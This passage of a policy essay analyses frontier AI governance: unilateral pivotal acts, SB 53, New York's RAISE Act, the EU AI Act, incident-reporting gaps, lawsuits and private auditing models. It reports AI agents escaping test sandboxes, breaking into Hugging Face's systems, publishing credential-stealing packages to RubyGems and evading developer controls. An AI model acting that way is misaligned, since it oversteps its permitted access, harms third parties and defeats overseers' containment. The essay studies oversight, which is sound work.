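Another commenter proposed a narrower rule under which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. The developer would weigh the risk that its own AI was unsafe against the risk of waiting, and the commenter saw no obvious reason to expect developers to be biased in that calculation.

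The rule can go wrong even if none of them is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some drastic step alone. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see this and refrain, but it takes only one to go ahead, and that will be whoever overestimates the benefits most. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and rabbits later ruined large areas of farmland.

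Suppose five developers could each force the others to stop, force is not needed, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%, four times the chance that any particular developer makes the mistake. With ten developers, it is 65%. If each developer had only a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of five acts would be about 5%, so the curse matters most when the decision is difficult.

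The outcome depends on more than the leading developer's judgement, because the case for a pivotal act assumes that others will soon catch up. If the leader holds back, each developer that catches up faces the same choice, and only one has to decide wrongly for a mistaken pivotal act to go ahead.

A joint decision makes a mistaken use of force much less likely, but if the decision must be unanimous, one developer's error can block force that is needed. The table also covers the case where force is needed and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is not.

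| Who must agree | Force not needed, but used | Force needed, but not used |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity gives every developer a veto, so the most mistaken one can block a necessary step. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A majority vote works well whether the step is harmful or necessary, but Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A vote among those able to act would exclude anyone who had declined to build such AI because it was too dangerous, along with everyone else the act would affect.

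The figures in the table assume the developers err independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or wrong together, and every figure would become 10%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also remove the benefit of voting. Real developers probably fall in between, because they read the same research and hire from one another but examine different models. An outside body with its own evidence could be more useful than a fifth company with the same evidence as the other four.

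Developers who can't consult each other can still protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one example in the paper, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four agents should wait until its estimate exceeds the typical size of an error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that agents who learn from what others do are less exposed to the curse. If four equally capable rivals have chosen not to act, a fifth developer should suspect that it has missed something. The first developer to build AGI would learn much less from its rivals' inaction, because they may simply have been unable to act.

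Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied the majority have often done good, which is a problem for their theory. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of those with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. A simpler answer for pivotal acts is that Ellsberg gave the public information and let it decide what to do, whereas a developer that forced every rival to stop would take that decision away from everyone else.

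Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and institutions where these prevent people from acting alone, but national law only partly solves the problem because governments can still act alone. If five developers in two countries obeyed their governments, the number of parties able to act alone would fall from five to two. If each government had the same 10% chance of error, the chance of unnecessary force would fall from 41% to 19%.

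## How company promises become legal duties, and how duties lapse

A voluntary commitment becomes a legal duty when a legislature writes it into law. Legislatures that regulate frontier AI have mostly done this by requiring each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, rather than by writing detailed safety rules themselves. A public authority can then penalise a developer that departs from its framework.

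Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to sell a model with dangerous hacking skills until outsiders have tried to get around the model's filters. A developer that skips the test risks bad publicity, and if the promise has been codified, an attorney general can also ask a court to fine it, even though no legislator voted for that particular test. This approach lets the rules change as quickly as the technology does, but each developer decides how much to promise.

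### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law of this kind. According to METR (2026), it covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Legislature's digest, such a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law firm O'Melveny adds that developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

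New York's RAISE Act ended up nearly the same as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, and she signed them in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Unlike California, New York has a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, this office can write further rules, so it might tighten some requirements without a new statute.

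The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice gives the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

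Signatories to the code write a framework covering four kinds of risk, which METR lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code's incident rules are more demanding than the American ones. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

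| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main targets** | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Over 10^25 operations |
| **Framework** | Published | Published | Code signatories send it to the EU's AI Office |
| **First incident report** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Financial Services office and attorney general | European Commission |
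| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 |

The Commission's powers are by far the strongest of the three. Articles 92 and 93 of the act let it evaluate a model, using outside experts if it wishes, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. Under Article 101, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine would be up to €120 million, compared with at most $200,000 for one violation of SB 53.

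### Whether any of these laws sets a floor

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that a developer must meet regardless of its own policy. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. If it drops a safeguard from its framework the day before releasing a model without that safeguard, it has probably followed the law. Releasing the same model a day before the change would break the law, although the danger to the public is the same.

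The legal document may also differ from the policy a company is known for. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. When it withdrew its promise to pause two months later, it was therefore changing a policy it had kept separate from its legal obligations.

Codification can discourage ambitious promises. Under SB 53, a developer that delivers nine of the ten safeguards it promised could be fined, while one that promised only five and delivered them all would not be. Company lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording. But developers must publish their reasons for changing a framework, which makes weakening it more embarrassing, and an employee who sees the company break its framework has a specific violation to report.

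Legislators in both states considered stronger rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, let the attorney general seek a court order blocking a release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the forum post *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*. The post predicted that later amendments would remove or reduce this power. Such a rule would have set a minimum standard, but courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

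The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum standard. A developer can rewrite its safety framework, but it must still reduce systemic risks and secure its model adequately, and the Commission can disagree with it about whether it has. These requirements are vague, so the Commission and the European courts will decide how much they demand.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, so whether the model met the company's own framework became a legal question. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by leaving out safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

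The dispute was over a sentence that OpenAI called "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's reading depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods, but the company admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

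A court would have to decide how to read an unclear rule written by the company it binds. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are usually reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear law. If a developer can decide what its framework means in a report issued on release day, the framework can't restrain the developer much. Lawmakers also limited developers' liability late in the drafting of SB 53 by exempting false or misleading statements made in good faith, if reasonable under the circumstances, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

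Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case under SB 53 seems to have followed. The office may have investigated privately, so the lack of a public case does not clear OpenAI, but other developers have no ruling to learn from.

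### Which escapes developers had to report

The state cannot easily enforce a framework without knowing what happens inside the company, so the laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Yet OpenAI may not have had to tell California about even an apparently obvious case, the Hugging Face breach, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI.

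SB 53 has four categories of critical incident. Three require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach clearly met all of these conditions. The models got around their restrictions, but they may have used every available means to finish the task without trying to deceive anyone. The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to prove, because the damage was small and any future disaster was a long way off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation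 OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording, but it removes only one of the obstacles to a reporting duty.

Part of the gap was deliberate. The California Legislature's analysis lists a late change to the bill that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws probably wouldn't have covered the breach either. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered SB 53.

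OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that even in the EU it was unclear whether the company had to. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disrupted critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds companies or courts.

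The act also applies mainly to models on the European market. The internal model mostly responsible for the attack was not meant for release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The institute thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for the duty to report, and that the report then had to cover the internal model as well. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models might not have to be reported.

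Other incidents suggest the gap matters. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules in May or July, so neither case shows how developers will behave now that it can.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the company had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but probably not an earlier escape described by KQED, in which an OpenAI model left its closed environment and posted to the code-sharing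 site GitHub.

The Institute for Law & AI would go further by requiring developers to report any model that gets around its developer's controls, any autonomous cyberattack and any theft of unreleased weights, whether or not harm results. Officials could add categories by regulation. The proposal also addresses how little the reports must contain. Under SB 53, a developer need only give a "short and plain" description of the incident and say when it happened, why it counts as critical and whether the company was using the model internally. The law does not let the emergency office demand a technical investigation. Newsom has ordered officials to recommend amendments, including a new definition of critical incidents.

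The institute's approach is better because it depends on observable events. An engineer can usually tell that a model reached the internet without permission, but may need weeks to decide whether it was being deceptive. The drawback is more reports about minor escapes, and an office that receives hundreds of them would need staff who can recognise the few that matter.

### Suing over a safety promise under older laws

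California used laws that long predate frontier AI to bring its first major case against a frontier developer over loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes it as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

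The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and then failed to follow its own policies. The suit relies on California's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community. If the court agrees, a company's public assurances could be enforceable even if the company left them out of its SB 53 framework. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by promising less.

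The remedies could also be much larger than an SB 53 fine. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. The court had not ruled on the allegations by early December.

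The investigation has already produced information that SB 53's reports did not. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. A subpoena can bring out more information than a routine report, but it comes after the event and the company can resist it.

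The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is similarly looking into unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, as an official confirmed in September 2026, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency later sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas covering security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These would let investigators compare what the companies advertised with what they did.

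A broken safety promise can be a deceptive practice under the FTC's long-standing test if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has applied this test to privacy policies for decades. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, then settled for an order requiring better conduct. In 2019, it obtained a $5 billion penalty after accusing the company of violating that order.

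A false statement about current practice, such as "we monitor every test", clearly meets the legal test. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and then openly changed its mind. The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank choosing an AI supplier might care a lot about how that supplier contains its models, but someone paying for homework help probably would not. Hugging Face, the victim in the clearest case, was not harmed by believing an advertisement.

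The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This power might suit a containment failure better, since it does not require a broken promise. At the start of October, Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

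### How the federal duty to report lapsed

The federal government imposed reporting duties on frontier developers before any state did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

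Biden could create the duty quickly because he didn't need Congress, and Trump could end it just as quickly. A state statute is harder to remove because a president can't cancel it by signing an order, though Congress can override it or a court can strike it down.

Trump's allies therefore turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove that provision. If it had survived, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53 until 2035. Supporters tried again that autumn with a defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

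On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also directed officials to draft a federal bill that would override state laws. The order may have discouraged other states, but it did not stop the two that gave the administration most reason for concern. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

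### Whether Washington should override the states

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. The December order argued that fifty sets of rules would make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, and that some states were regulating activity beyond their borders. There is also a democratic argument for pre-emption, because a developer sells the same model across the country, so a rule made in Sacramento can affect people in Texas who can't vote in California.

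States are also poorly placed to judge some dangers. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, accept that states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to deal with national security. Even California's legislators accepted the case for uniform rules, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The attorneys general reply that states need to be free to protect their residents with existing laws and to try new ones. Officials in both parties hold this position. Iowa's attorney general, a Republican, was among those who complained to OpenAI in an August 2026 letter that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Bonta and a bipartisan group of his colleagues have also asked Congress to regulate large models, so many of the officials who defend state laws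 want federal ones too.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is weak for frontier safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt start-ups from most duties until their revenue reaches $500 million, and both require the same frameworks. Reporting deadlines differ, but a company that can meet New York's can also meet California's. Davis Polk notes that New York's regulator can accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. The complaint is stronger against other state AI laws, such as those on discrimination in hiring or lending, which cover many smaller firms and vary more.

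OpenAI calls its position "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states pass compatible laws while Congress argues, and the shared rules eventually become the national standard. Calvin wrote on X that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

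Much depends on what Congress would replace state laws with. A federal law with equal or stronger duties would save developers some paperwork and protect people in every state. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement, so developers would have gone back to enforcing their own promises. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting but leave general laws in place, so states could probably still bring suits like California's.

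## Private auditors and industry bodies under state supervision

Laws such as SB 53 require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but few governments employ enough people who can check that they do. The state can delegate the checking to private bodies, as it has in other industries for decades, with very mixed results.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules and inspect their clients, while the government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

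Suppose the government wants models to be safe enough that skilled testers can get weapons advice out of them in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. One private regulator might require filters, while another might make developers vet their users. Developers will prefer whichever costs them less, so the regulators have a reason to look for cheap methods that work. Private regulators can also pay AI researchers more than a civil service can.

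A developer may simply want the least demanding regulator. If a regulator's clients often miss the target, the government will notice and can revoke the regulator's licence, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a careless regulator this way. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, compared with 0.2% under a careful regulator. The careless regulator still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The government would have to judge it on tests and near misses, which takes much of the expertise that delegation was meant to make unnecessary.

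The market would also be tiny. If Belfield's estimate of five to ten frontier companies is right, three private regulators would have two or three clients each, and offending one client could cost a regulator half its income. Revoking a regulator's licence would also be difficult, because the others might not have the staff to take over its clients. Accounting already has this problem. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, left four firms to audit most large American companies, and officials have worried ever since about losing another.

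### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would gain protection from tort suits, in which injured people claim compensation, when a customer's misuse of a model caused the harm.

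Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and would rather have several private bodies try different methods. These bodies would examine the whole company, because models change almost weekly and a rule tied to a particular model soon goes out of date. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might get into antitrust trouble if they exchanged it directly.

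The reward for certification is probably too small where the danger is greatest. The developer worth $20 billion in the earlier example expects to lose $200 million to lawsuits, so certification would save it at most that much, even if all the damage came from misuse. No developer in that position would choose a certifier that required the $500 million safeguard. Business from customers who demand certification might make up some of the difference.

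Victims of misuse would lose their claim against a certified developer. If courts would rarely have held a developer responsible for a customer's crime, victims would lose little, but the developer would also gain little by joining. The protection is a strong incentive only if it blocks suits that victims could have won. Shavell recommends combining regulation with liability, and this protection would remove the developer's liability for misuse.

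### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 was close to Ball's idea and would have given certified developers a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Illinois's SB 315 makes annual audits compulsory.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, has the most detailed scheme. It divides developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations into tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the tier below.

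| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

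The annual auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, a judgment that SB 53 leaves to the developer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not avoid obligations by promising almost nothing.

The verifier tests only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure. Two honest verifiers could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and still disagree about how much the model would have to speed up medical research to justify that risk.

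At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot tone it down first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weakness, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fix is adequate. If new evidence undermines an earlier clean report, the verifier must say so within seven days. A developer that refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to $1 million a day.

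But the bill does not clearly require developers to follow a verifier's recommendations. They can be fined for failing duties such as hiring a verifier, opening their records and replying on time. If a developer replied that it disagreed, officials might have little power to make it comply until the danger became imminent, unless their own regulations gave them more. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

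The government has much more power once a danger is imminent. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to suspend a model's training, release or internal use, without warning if necessary. This first order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, but during that period courts may hear only constitutional challenges to the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs fresh findings to renew it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also stop the president and other officials from restricting models because of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means.

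Ball would protect the developer from lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the verifier. A victim could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might dare to verify a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. Victims could still sue the developer, which seems better than Ball's approach. But a lazy verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had recommended the right fix and the developer ignored it.

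Pre-emption of state law has held up the FRONTIER Act. The bill came from a larger draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In June, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop that provision (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is narrower, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets of the Act's ban on new state rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports.

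Trahan has since changed course. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but the full text had not appeared ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The House had not voted on the bill by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

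### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose and pay its auditor and its verifier. An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence of this arrangement's effects.

Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private environmental firm, which each plant used to choose and pay. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned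 more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had recorded a number just under the limit, and some had probably never taken a reading. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

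The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. This is a modest change for the average plant, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

The experiment changed several things at once, including random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat visits, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A frontier model is also much harder to measure than smoke. That probably makes biased auditing a bigger problem, since an auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when nobody can check the findings with an instrument.

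The FRONTIER Act bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but nothing suggests that Gujarat's auditors had such contracts. Wanting the plant's business the following year was enough to skew their reports. The bill includes a version of the repeat visits, because the Under Secretary can order a second assessment to validate the first, but it lacks the central fund and the random assignment.

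It would be easy to charge very large developers a levy and have the Under Secretary assign each of them a verifier for a fixed term. This would remove the competition for clients on which Hadfield and Clark's market depends, though verifiers could still compete for assignments by being accurate. With only three or four qualified verifiers, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but at least the developer wouldn't control it.

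*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors, without making the government bigger. A fund to pay auditors and a lottery to assign them would need few officials. Utah probably couldn't impose either measure on frontier developers under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, but Trahan's rewrite might allow it.

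### The Boeing 737 MAX

A government can also delegate checking to the company itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees carry out certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees approved parts of the company's designs while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not find out. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

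In 2020, the House transport committee reported that its investigation had found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a problem and did not pass it on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more say over who does this work and banned managers from interfering with it.

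The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at any time. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency still left it in service while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when many other countries already had. So the power to revoke approval doesn't protect anyone if the regulator depends on the company to tell it how serious a problem is, or is reluctant to halt an important product.

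The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of this because its verifiers are outsiders with a right to see unredacted records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight will still begin too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. The Boeing case supports the point about records, since investigators could piece together what the company's staff had known largely from their emails and messages.

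### Chemical makers and reactor operators

Industry bodies are another form of private oversight, and they can call on engineers that no government could hire. Two American industry bodies were formed after terrible publicity and turned out very differently.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The US chemical makers' association later started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside checks and had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

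Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using pollution data for about 3,600 plants. Members of the programme cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong, plausibly because they had the most to gain from the programme's good name and could use it without doing the work. King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so some of the difference may have another cause, but they found no sign that the codes helped.

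Reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how teams of engineers, some borrowed from other power companies, closely inspected and rated each plant. INPO's president revealed the ratings to the companies' chief executives, all in one room. The executives of badly run plants had to face colleagues who knew that one more accident could end the whole industry.

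Embarrassment did not always get plant owners to act. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the owner did little. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees concludes that INPO needed the backing of the commission, which could force a reactor to close even when executives ignored a private rating.

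Chemical companies also had a federal regulator, but Responsible Care produced nothing it could use, because no outsider checked whether members followed the codes. INPO, by contrast, knew which plants were bad, and the commission could close them.

AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. American power companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could show a neighbour how they ran a reactor without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be sending engineers to inspect each other's most valuable secrets. They do share the fear that one company's disaster would bring heavy regulation on everyone. INPO's reports are also confidential, so the public has to trust that its pressure on companies works.

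| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who could stop the activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | State regulator | Auditors missed most particulate violations |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central fund | State regulator | About 80% fewer false passes |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing | FAA | Problems did not reach the FAA |
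| Responsible Care | No outside checker | – | Nobody within the programme | Members improved more slowly |
| INPO | INPO itself | All members, through dues | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Private pressure worked, with the regulator's help |

Judging by these cases, the power to shut a company down is necessary but achieves little without honest information, and the information was honest only where the company neither chose nor directly paid its inspector. Five cases from four industries are too few to prove this. Still, the FRONTIER Act includes a power to stop a developer but doesn't provide for inspectors to be chosen independently, which would be much easier to add than a power to stop a developer.

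### Insurers as private enforcers

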